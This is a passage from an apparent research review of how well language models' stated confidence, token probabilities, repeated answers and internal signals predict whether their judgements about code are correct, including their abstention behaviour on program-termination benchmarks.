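| Qwen3-14B | 95% / 95% | 93% / 63% | 94% / 95% | 92% / about 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% / 67% | 95% / 16% | 93% / 67% | 93% / 45% |
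| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% / 83% | 89% / 33% | 96% / 68% | 79% / 32% |

Of the 24 averages for stated confidence, 23 lie between 87% and 98%, while the accuracies range from 16% to 98%. So a model in this study was well calibrated mainly when it was right about 95% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 looks very well calibrated on CRUXEval outputs, but when predicting the next statement its accuracy was 25 points lower and its confidence only 5 points lower. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 95% on REval outputs to about 50% on CRUXEval outputs, but its confidence fell by only 2 points. The paper doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

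The same scores also show how far confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If $r$ is accuracy and $E$ is the paper's "ECE", the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r + \bar{c} - E) - r\bar{c}}{r(1-r)}$$

For DeepSeek-V3 on CRUXEval outputs, this difference is about 7 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on line execution, it is less than 1 point. DeepSeek-R1 did better on CRUXEval outputs, with a difference of about 15 points, but it made so few mistakes that this estimate is imprecise.

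A player who relied on DeepSeek-V3 to predict outputs like those in CRUXEval should therefore read "90%" as about a two-in-three chance. The correction may be smaller when predicting whether a rival will cooperate. That is a yes-or-no question, like whether a line of code executes, and on the line-execution task five of the six models stated confidence within about 10 points of their accuracy. But if most of the lines in the test execute, a model could score well by usually answering "yes", and its confidence would be too high on a more balanced set of questions.

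### Asking the model to reconsider

Wang and colleagues hoped that making a model doubt its answer would lower its confidence to a realistic level. For DeepSeek-V3 on CRUXEval outputs, average confidence fell from 90% to 67%, close to its 66% accuracy, and its Brier score improved from 0.257 to 0.194. The paper's "ECE" got worse, rising from 0.337 to 0.388, because that measure penalizes moderate confidence.

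The instruction to imagine that the answer was wrong did harm when the original confidence was already about right. Qwen3-14B was right about line execution 95% of the time, and its stated confidence was close to that. With the instruction, its average confidence fell to about 50% and its Brier score worsened from 0.048 to 0.285. Over all 36 combinations of model and task, the Brier score improved in 16, worsened in 18 and stayed the same in 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most overconfident model, improved on every task, and DeepSeek-R1 improved on none. The instruction seems to lower confidence whether or not it needs lowering, so anyone using it would first have to know that the model is overconfident.

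The other follow-up was to have a fresh copy of the model rate the answer, because a model may be biased towards an answer it has just given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this for questions outside programming. On grade-school maths problems, models were up to 19.5% more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. But a fresh copy did little to reduce DeepSeek-V3's overconfidence on CRUXEval outputs, where the copy's average confidence was 86%, still 20 points above the accuracy. The fresh copy improved the Brier score in only 18 of the 36 combinations.

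### What scaling can and cannot correct

Platt scaling gave much more consistent gains. It lowered the Brier score of the original stated confidence in 28 of the 36 combinations, left it unchanged in 4 and raised it slightly in 4. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on next statements, the score fell from 0.764 to 0.136. But ignoring the model's confidence and giving every answer a 16% chance of being right would have scored slightly better, at 0.131.

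This comparison is fair in every case because average confidence and accuracy are about equal after scaling, which also gives the Performance Score the right baseline and makes it a proper skill score. Its median across the 36 combinations is below 0.02, so scaled confidence was typically less than 2% better than giving every answer the same confidence. The score was below the German weather service's minimum of 0.05 in 23 of the 36 combinations, and it was zero or negative in 13 of those 23.

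Suppose $A$ is 3 and $B$ is -2. A stated 100% becomes 73%, 90% becomes 67%, and 80% becomes 60%. The figures are lower and closer together, but their order is the same. Wang and colleagues warn that this narrowing makes it harder to tell trustworthy answers from doubtful ones. That is true in practice, but scaling is probably not the cause. A curve that keeps answers in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so the original figures were no better at ranking the answers and only looked more informative because a gap between 80% and 100% seems meaningful.

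Scaling can reverse the order of the confidence scores if the curve slopes downwards. This seems to have happened with Qwen3-1.7B on next statements, which had the largest skill score of the 36, at 0.159. In the derived figures, its right answers had about 7 points less confidence than its wrong ones, so its confidence was informative only if lower confidence was taken as a sign of a right answer.

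Rathnasuriya and Yang got a similar result with token probabilities when models wrote programs. Calibration brought the probabilities into line with the pass rate, but the calibrated scores were little better than that rate at predicting whether a program would pass. Fitting a calibration curve requires marked answers, which are already enough to calculate the model's accuracy, so for most of these models, asking for confidence too would add almost nothing.

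### Why the figures cluster near the top

We can also use the scores to estimate how much each model's confidences varied. The standard deviation was at most about 4 percentage points around an average of 98% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on line execution, and about 10 points around an average of 90% for DeepSeek-V3 on CRUXEval outputs. Confidences that vary this little can't distinguish many levels of risk.

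Small models can state even more uniform confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It was right on 57% of them but stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7%, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of up to 0.837 on the same questions, so the model contained information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

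One of Cacioli's experiments suggests how a model could acquire this habit. Cacioli tried to train Gemma to state confidence that matched how often it got a question right in ten attempts. The first training set kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly every example paired an answer with a confidence of 95%. After training, the share of near-maximum confidences rose to 98.4% and AUROC fell to 0.509. When the training set also included questions the model got wrong, AUROC rose to 0.774, although the model then said either 5% or 95% almost every time. Ordinary training text may also contain few examples of someone giving an answer with a low probability that it is right. Nobody has shown that this causes the habit in larger models.

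In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced the inflated confidence ratings to particular parts of two models with about 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confidently wrong answers with the correct ones and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They focused on cases where this lowered the model's confidence, and looked for the components responsible for the difference.

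Zhao and colleagues found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Fewer than 0.6% of the network's connections were enough to reproduce more than 85% of the effect, and cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Within each model, the components were largely the same across question sets. They responded to the model having committed to an answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer was correct. A mechanism like this would produce the pattern in the code results, where confidence stays near 90% while accuracy falls sharply. However, the evidence comes only from factual questions, and the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

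Zhao and colleagues also reduced the effect by replacing the activity of ten components with an average value, which cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018. The low ECE shows little by itself, since giving every answer the same suitably low confidence would also produce an ECE near zero. They suspect that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthens the bias, but they could not compare models before and after this training because both of their main models had already been through it.

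### Newer models

No published results appear to cover the confidence that frontier models of 2026 state when predicting a program's output. The nearest evidence comes from models that judge whether a change to a program is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 real software tasks. Another instance of the same model then read each proposed change, with read-only access to the surrounding code, and estimated the probability that the change was correct.

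| Model | Changes that passed | Average stated probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three were overconfident by more than 30 points, and their confidence barely separated good changes from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, none of these AUROCs is clearly different from chance. Across all the ways Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates, 62% of the estimates for failing changes were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for passing changes were below 30%. The equivalent in a program game would be many confident false acceptances and few confident false rejections.

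Scaling had the same limitation here as in the older study. For GPT-5.2-Codex it reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration, but it couldn't improve the AUROC of 0.58 because it keeps the estimates in the same order. Telling the model to look for bugs before estimating lowered its confidence by 11 points on changes that passed and 12 points on changes that failed, so this also changed the overall level of confidence without improving the ranking. For the other two models, confidence fell further on the failing changes, but the difference could be due to chance.

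In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both far too confident, and both were more confident in GPT's changes than in Gemini's. GPT gave its own changes an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's changes 91% and its own 72%. GPT's changes passed more often in the main experiment, so both models may have been responding to quality. The test therefore doesn't establish that a model will trust a rival's program more if the same model wrote it.

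These tasks are harder than most program games. The changes in this collection average 107 lines across four files, and the model has to judge them against a written description of what the software should do. In a program game, the rival's program could be much shorter, and whether it cooperates is a more precise question. The degree of overconfidence may therefore be different in program games, but these results show that better models are still overconfident.

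*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports results for more recent models. Each model rebuilt an existing program from scratch, using only the compiled version and its documentation, and then scored its own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests determined the true score. The models were estimating quality rather than the probability of being right, but such estimates can be too high or too low in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points, though not when it failed badly. On one very large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

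Results outside programming suggest that confidence responds to difficulty, but not enough. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence between 90% and 100% on almost every question in a question-answering test. On one version of the test, its answers in that range averaged 98.5% confidence and 83% accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave the Ultra version of the same model 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average stated chance of resolving one was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. Compared with those test answers, confidence on the conjectures was about 37 points lower, while the success rate was about 73 points lower.

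When models write code, their calibration can also be worse on benchmarks where they solve fewer problems. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) includes a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.086 on a benchmark where it solved 85% of the problems, but between 0.36 and 0.42 on three benchmarks where it solved 34% to 40%.

Some recent models use the whole confidence scale. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about physical scenes, calculations, the wording of books and facts that a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its confidence across the full range, was right more often when it was more confident, and tended to be slightly underconfident. Its Brier score of 0.103 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best. Five of the 15 models did worse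 than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score, at 0.367.

A player therefore can't apply a correction measured on one model to another. Subtracting 20 points would make GPT-5.5's ratings of its own programs about right on average, but it would make most of Opus 5's worse.

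## Do token probabilities or repeated answers reveal more than the stated figure?

Repeated answers often reveal more than a stated figure. Token probabilities help in some settings but mislead in others. Most of the evidence comes from models judging their own code, so it applies only partly to a player judging a rival's program.

### Why probable code can be wrong

A token probability measures how expected a piece of text is, and models are good at estimating this. Spiess and colleagues found in 2024 that when Codex, an early OpenAI code model, predicted code one token at a time, its probabilities closely matched how often it was right. But a tiny change can reverse what a program does. If the letter-counting program used `>=` in place of `>`, it would cooperate with an exact copy of itself instead of defecting. Both versions are ordinary Python, so a model could give either one a high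 probability.

Spiess and colleagues also tested thousands of single-line completions in real projects. Of the lines whose tokens averaged above 90% probability, only 52% passed the project's tests.

The results depended heavily on how the token probabilities were combined. For GPT-3.5, the product of the probabilities had an ECE of 0.15 on single lines but 0.63 on the whole functions of HumanEval. The average had an ECE of 0.46 on single lines and 0.23 on whole functions. Multiplying many probabilities gives a value close to zero for a whole function, yet GPT-3.5 got 65% of the functions right. The average stays high for a single line, although only 33% of the lines passed. A low ECE for either formula may therefore reflect little more than the length of the code and the difficulty of the task.

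Token probability was more useful when the model judged finished code. Spiess and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a function it had written was correct, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". After Platt scaling, this signal had a skill score of 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. GPT-3.5's stated confidence scored -0.05 and 0.02. A token probability can therefore be more informative than the stated figure, at least when the answer is a single word about existing code. For single lines, both signals scored zero, and the advantage was small or absent for the other two models.

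Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. They counted a model-written program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted an attack. Only 12% to 17% of the programs from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did both. Confidence based on the program's tokens had an ECE of about 0.80 for both models, compared with about 0.46 and 0.25 for stated confidence. ECE does not measure how well either signal separated secure programs from insecure ones.

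The same study reports an ECE near zero for a measure based on 20 repeated samples. That measure is the share of samples that pass the tests, so nobody could know it before running the samples.

### A test of 23 signals

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested a much wider range of signals on four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They computed six signals from the prompt alone and 17 from the generated code, including token probabilities, differences between repeated samples, and a language model's assessment of the finished program.

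None of the 17 signals reached an AUROC of 0.70 at separating programs that passed their tests from programs that failed. The tests came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The best signal for each model and benchmark scored between 0.60 and 0.70, but the best signal varied. Most prompt signals scored between 0.52 and 0.62, though one reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+.

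If confidence is informative, accepting only the programs with the highest confidence should raise the pass rate. This worked for CodeLlama on MBPP+, where 46% of its programs passed overall, compared with 66% of the tenth with the highest average token probability. OpenCoder's pass rate did not improve, at 71% overall, 71% in the top tenth and 67% in the top quarter.

On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark of 1,140 tasks that draw on many software libraries, the same filter did worse than random selection. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks, so 285 programs chosen at random would include about 18 that pass, but the 285 programs with the highest confidence included none. Failing programs had a higher average token probability than passing ones, 0.956 against 0.943. The same was true of their least certain tenth of tokens, which averaged 0.73 in failing programs and 0.60 in passing ones. Perhaps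 the failing programs contained more repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Testing the filter on MBPP+ would not have revealed this problem.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared two of the models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The average for its passing programs rose about as much, so the AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.52 to 0.51. DeepSeek-Coder's failing programs also received higher probabilities after tuning, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. Instruction tuning can raise the probability a model gives to failing programs whether or not it improves how well those probabilities separate passing programs from failing ones.

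Calibration added almost no skill, even where it seemed to help most. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score was only 0.001. The highest skill score on MBPP+ was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder.

Finally, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which would carry no penalty. The models still tended to write code. In the published example, OpenCoder had to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but it wrote a program that checks whether it is the sum of two squares. The paper gives no count of how often each model abstained, so this result is weaker than the others. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may have more informative token probabilities.

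### What reasoning does to the final token

A reader usually writes out its reasoning before its verdict, which changes what the probability of the verdict means. Let $x$ be the question, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $a$ the verdict. The overall probability that the model reaches verdict $a$ is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

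The probability of the final token is only the last factor, $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the one chain of reasoning that the model wrote. Suppose the model judges the letter-counting rival ten times. In seven attempts it counts more Cs and concludes that the rival will cooperate, and in three it counts more Ds and concludes the opposite. The verdict follows from the count the model has already written, so the final token might have a probability of 99% in all ten attempts. But only 70% of the attempts predict cooperation, and that share is an estimate of $P(a \mid x)$.

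*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that reasoning can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer to a question about an image. In one example, a model measured a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose as its reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. When models answered immediately, the probability of the answer's tokens was often the best signal of whether the answer was right. With reasoning, it became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where accuracy improved. The decline was larger in a model trained to reason than in one only prompted to. Agreement among ten answers remained reliable throughout.

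Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length alone does not explain the effect. The mechanism is not specific to images, so a model that reasons about code before answering should show the same effect.

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) recommends one remedy, which is to use the probabilities of the reasoning and ignore those of the answer. If a model splits its probability between "eight" and "nine" while counting Cs, that uncertainty may no longer show by the time it writes "cooperates". *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) offers some support. On mathematics questions, measures that covered the whole text had a lower ECE than measures of the answer alone, though in some settings the difference was within the margin of error. Turning reasoning off would also avoid the problem, but models predict outputs much less accurately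 without it.

### When repeated answers agree

Repeated answers are easy to compare when each is a single word, but harder to compare when each is a program. Two programs can look different and behave identically, and a function that finds the largest number in a list can differ by one character from one that finds the smallest. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares programs by running them. For each task, a model writes 100 candidate programs, which the researchers run on up to 20 inputs, a mix of typical and extreme cases. The similarity of two candidates is the share of inputs on which they return the same value or fail with the same type of error.

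The method turns these similarities into one uncertainty score. It puts them in a table with a row and a column for each of the $N$ candidates, divides every entry by $N$, and calculates the entropy of the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

If candidates in the same group behave identically and candidates in different groups never match, each nonzero $\lambda_k$ is the share of candidates in one group. For 100 candidates, the uncertainty is 0 if they form one group, 0.15 if they form two groups of 50, and 1 if each candidate is its own group.

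Ren and colleagues report a correlation of up to -0.98 between uncertainty and correctness across tasks, which does not show how well the method rates individual programs. For GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, the order of tasks from least to most uncertain almost exactly matched their order from most to least successful. The paper describes success as a yes-or-no outcome, but such an outcome could not give a rank correlation stronger than -0.87 unless some tasks tied on uncertainty. The researchers probably used the share of each task's candidate programs that passed.

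In that case, part of the correlation is automatic, because correct programs for a task mostly behave alike. If 90 of the 100 candidates are correct, at least 90 will agree. The more informative finding is that wrong candidates seldom agree with each other to the same extent. The method did less well at identifying tasks on which at least one candidate passed, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.92 across eight models and four benchmarks. It still did far better than average token probability, whose correlation with success was close to zero in every case.

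The correlation also depends on the number of candidates sampled. In one comparison, it was -0.53 with five candidates, -0.80 with 25 and -0.83 with 100, so 25 could provide most of the benefit.

Agreement between repeated answers is a poor sign of correctness when a model makes the same mistake every time. One HumanEval task asks for the even digits between two numbers, which can only be 2, 4, 6 or 8. DeepSeek-Coder's candidate programs consistently returned even numbers instead, including 10 and 12. The model's uncertainty was low, at 0.05, but none of the programs passed.

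Different bugs can also produce the same wrong answer. *ExeCRE* (2026) gives an example with three correct programs and four wrong ones, which contain two types of bug. On two inputs, only one type of bug affects the output, so the majority answer is right. On a third input, both types produce the same wrong answer, so the majority is wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak link between agreement and accuracy on ordinary questions too. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Asking several different models may help, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that disagreement across models tracks the correctness of generated code more closely than disagreement within a single model.

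Agreement among repeated answers should also be less informative about whether a rival program will cooperate than about its exact output, because a verdict on cooperation can be wrong in only one way. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts at a particular program. If it is predicting a string, and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong strings, each wrong string gets 6% of the attempts, and the right string is by far the most common answer. If it can only answer "cooperates" or "defects", the wrong verdict gets 60% of the attempts, and taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely.

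A player could recover some of the lost information by comparing the intermediate values in each attempt. If one attempt concludes "cooperates" from nine Cs and another from seven, they agree on the verdict but disagree on the count behind it.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain information about correctness that its output does not show. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for it in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, recorded its hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each layer) and found the main direction in which the states for correct and incorrect programs differed. To score a new program, they measured how far the model's hidden state for that program lay along that direction.

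In the first experiment, each model had to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench tasks, selection by the hidden-state score was correct 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Selection by the models' own true-or-false judgements was correct 24% to 41% of the time. Picking the program with the highest average token likelihood was correct only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

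That last result suggests a flaw in the comparison. The correct programs were the benchmark's reference solutions, whereas language models had written all the wrong ones. A model may give higher probability to code in a model's style, whether or not the code works. The hidden-state score may also partly reflect who wrote a program.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers fitted the score to pairs in which the same model had written both the correct and the incorrect program, so authorship could not distinguish them. Accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to between 12% and 33%, but on HumanEval two of the four models did slightly better than before, at 48% and 63%. The fitting used only five tasks, which could explain some of the inconsistency. The hidden states probably contain some information about correctness, but less than the first comparison implies.

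In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the hidden states that models produced while writing code. It was up to 20% more accurate than classifiers built on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two separate code models. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that the hidden states of two models were more spread out for failing programs than for passing ones in many of the middle and later layers, even though token probabilities barely separated the two groups.

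### Judging a rival's code instead

Bui and colleagues' classifier would be of little use for judging a rival's program, because it reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the program, and a player receives only the text. Ribeiro and colleagues' approach is more suitable because the model reads finished code, including code from other sources. A player would still need access to that model's hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models. The score would also have to be fitted again, because it measures whether a program meets a description, and a program that always defects may have no bugs.

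Average token probability has no direct equivalent either, because the reader does not write the rival's program. The reader could calculate how probable the rival's text is, but this would mostly measure how familiar the code looks. The closest signals in the Rathnasuriya and Yang study, in which a language model judged a finished program, had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63.

Misread instructions should cause fewer confident mistakes when a model predicts what a rival's code will do, because the code itself determines the answer. DeepSeek-Coder went wrong on the even-digits task because it misread an instruction in English, and predicting what a program does involves no such instruction. Reading someone else's code may also remove the extra confidence that models have in their own answers. But a model can still repeat the same mistake when it reads code, and agreement among its answers will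 then be as misleading as it is for generated code.

When a model judges existing code, its confidence can mean confidence that the program is correct or confidence that its own verdict is correct. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) separates the two. If a model asked whether a program is correct gives "Yes" a probability of 10% and "No" 90%, its confidence that the program is correct is 10%, but its confidence in its "No" verdict is 90%. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's verdict needs the second figure.

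No published study appears to test either token probability or agreement among answers as a measure of confidence in output prediction. Sultan and colleagues made the closest use of agreement when they took a unanimous vote of model answers on whether C programs terminate, since the models were reading code they had not written.

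## Do models decline to judge programs they cannot judge?

Recent reasoning models hardly ever decline. When Sultan and colleagues asked models whether programs terminate, GPT-5 answered "unknown" 0.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.3% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on how often their verdicts were right and how heavily a wrong verdict is penalized. The test programs came from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software that checks other software, and its scoring rules set the penalty.

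| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", and it does | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", right, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", right, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", but it does | −16 |
| "Terminates", but it does not | −32 |

A witness is a graph of the program's states containing a cycle, offered as proof that the program can run forever. A separate tool checks whether the program can follow that cycle. The largest penalty is for missing an endless loop, which could freeze the software.

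### When declining pays

Suppose a model has confidence $p$ that a program terminates. Answering "terminates" earns $2p - 32(1-p)$ points on average, which is more than the zero for "unknown" only if

$$p > \frac{32}{34} \approx 94.1\%.$$

For "does not terminate" with a valid witness, the average score is $p - 16(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed $16/17$, also 94.1%. In general, if a right answer gains $G$ and a wrong one loses $L$, answering raises the score on average when confidence is above $L/(G+L)$.

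The bar for "does not terminate" is higher in practice, because models often reach the right verdict but fail to produce a valid witness. If a share $v$ of right verdicts come with a valid witness, a right verdict earns $v$ points on average, and the bar becomes $16/(16+v)$. The share was 41.4% for GPT-5 and 24.8% for Qwen3-32B, which puts their bars at 97.5% and 98.5%. The competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers approves it, while Sultan and colleagues used only one checker, so the official bar would probably be a little lower.

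Of GPT-5's "does not terminate" verdicts, 40.1% were right and had a valid witness. Since 41.4% of the right verdicts had one, 40.1/41.4, or 96.9%, of the verdicts were right. That is above the 94.1% bar but below the 97.5% bar. If every program counts equally, these verdicts lost about 0.1 points each on average, so GPT-5 would have scored slightly better by answering "unknown" instead. Its "terminates" verdicts were right about 99% of the time, comfortably above the bar for those verdicts.

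A model with access to the checker could do better without estimating its confidence. A "does not terminate" verdict with an invalid witness earns nothing if it is right and loses 16 points if it is wrong, so "unknown" is never a worse answer. If GPT-5 checked each witness first and answered "unknown" when the check failed, it would keep the 41% of its right verdicts that earn a point and, provided the checker is sound, remove the wrong ones. Similarly, DupocBot cooperates in program games only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

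### How often the models declined

The prompt warned the models that wrong answers lose points and that a wrong "terminates" loses the most, and it recommended leaving the verdict blank if they could not decide with confidence. But it did not give the point values, so no model could have calculated the 94.1% threshold.

The table shows how often each model declined when it answered once, and how often its result was "unknown" under a voting rule that combines ten answers. A perfect score is 4,079, and PROTON, the specialised tool that won the competition, scored 3,685.

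| Model | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown", vote of ten | Score, one answer | Score, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 3% | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3% | 8% | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 6% | 22% | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 23% | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 30% | −5,145 | 546 |

GPT-4o, the only model here without reasoning training, declined far more often than the others. It still scored far below zero, the score for declining every program. The programs it declined averaged 11,684 tokens, compared with 3,887 for those it wrongly said would terminate and 1,595 for those it wrongly said would not. Declining long programs helped, since GPT-4o outscored Qwen3-32B on the longer two-thirds of the collection despite being a worse judge overall. But it scored badly on short programs, which it declined less often.

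CWM and Qwen3-32B had almost the same F1 scores, which count "unknown" as a mistake. They scored 0.91 and 0.90 on terminating programs and 0.80 and 0.78 on the others. But CWM answered "unknown" three times as often, and Sultan and colleagues give this as a reason it scored higher on the measure that doesn't penalize that answer.

A few programs can change the totals a lot, because the competition gives equal weight to four categories of very different sizes. By its formula, a wrong "terminates" answer loses about 550 points in the smallest category, which has 34 programs, and about 10 in the largest, which has about 1,800. The weights don't change the break-even points, because they multiply gains and losses equally.

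### Turning disagreement into "unknown"

The voting rule accepts a verdict only if ten answers, drawn at random from 20, all agree. It works well against mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. If a model is right in 90% of its attempts at a program, and the attempts are independent, all ten answers are right 35% of the time and almost never all wrong. The result is "unknown" the other 65% of the time. The rule therefore discards many right verdicts on such programs, but it still improves the score if more than one in 17 of the "terminates" verdicts it discards were wrong.

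With voting, GPT-4o's score rose the most, from −5,145 to 546, followed by Qwen3-32B's, from 225 to 2,895. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 711 points, although its F1 score on non-terminating programs fell from 0.96 to 0.89. An evaluator who counts "unknown" as a mistake would conclude that voting made Claude worse.

Voting helps much less when a model repeats a mistake. If it is wrong in 95% of its attempts at a program, all ten votes are wrong 60% of the time. GPT-5's small gain from voting shows that its answers are consistent. This is weaker evidence of better calibration than Sultan and colleagues suggest, because a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would gain nothing from voting. The evidence that GPT-5's consistent answers are usually right comes from its accuracy.

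The rule also ignores "unknown" votes, so nine "unknown" votes and one "terminates" produce the verdict "terminates". This could discard useful caution, especially from GPT-4o, which voted "unknown" so often. Counting "unknown" as dissent would be more cautious. Requiring only nine matching votes out of ten would be less strict, and would recover some correct verdicts that a single stray vote had blocked. Sultan and colleagues leave other thresholds to future work.

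### Is it a fault to decline so rarely?

On most of these programs, GPT-5 had little reason to decline. A model that is right 99% of the time when it answers "terminates" should usually give that answer, even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 16 times the reward for a right one. So a low rate of "unknown" answers is not a fault in itself. But high average accuracy can hide groups of programs on which the model should have declined.

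Multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once, are one such group. They made up about 6% of the collection, and GPT-5 failed on 15% of them, mostly by answering "does not terminate" about programs that do. If all those failures were of that kind, GPT-5 lost at least 0.7 points per program, even if every right answer earned the full 2 points:

$$0.85 \times 2 - 0.15 \times 16 = -0.7$$

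The model would have scored higher if it had declined to judge all of these programs. It could have scored higher still by withholding only its "does not terminate" verdicts on them. By contrast, it failed on 1.3% of the largest group, which made up about a quarter of the collection, and on almost none of the programs built around ordinary loops, arrays or recursion.

It is less clear whether the models tended to decline long programs, on which all five scored lower. The non-terminating programs that GPT-5 wrongly said would terminate averaged 13,492 tokens, while those it declined averaged 6,658. So its few refusals did not fall mainly on the long programs where it made its most heavily penalized mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, declining programs that averaged 16,144 tokens, but it declined only about one in 300. These averages come from few programs, and some programs in the collection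 exceed 90,000 tokens, so one or two could shift the averages considerably.

GPT-5's low refusal rate was therefore reasonable for the collection as a whole but not for its multi-threaded programs. A player who faced mostly multi-threaded rivals would need a reader that declined to judge much more often.

### Questions that have no answer

Every program in the SV-COMP collection either terminates or does not, so "unknown" there always means that the model could not find the answer. In a program game, a reader can also face a question that has no answer:

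```python
from ledger import trust

def play(rival_source):
    return "C" if trust(rival_source) > 0.5 else "D"
```

A player that has not seen the `ledger` module cannot tell from this code what the program will do, and neither could a stronger model. The right response is to point out that the module is missing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models mainly on this second kind of problem. Its 20 sets of questions include questions with false premises, questions that nobody can answer and problems that lack necessary details. Some of the last kind are ordinary maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The study measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

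Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models from which they had been trained. The drop extended to maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Letting one of them, s1.1, use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate on answerable problems, but it declined no more often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. Among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how often they declined.

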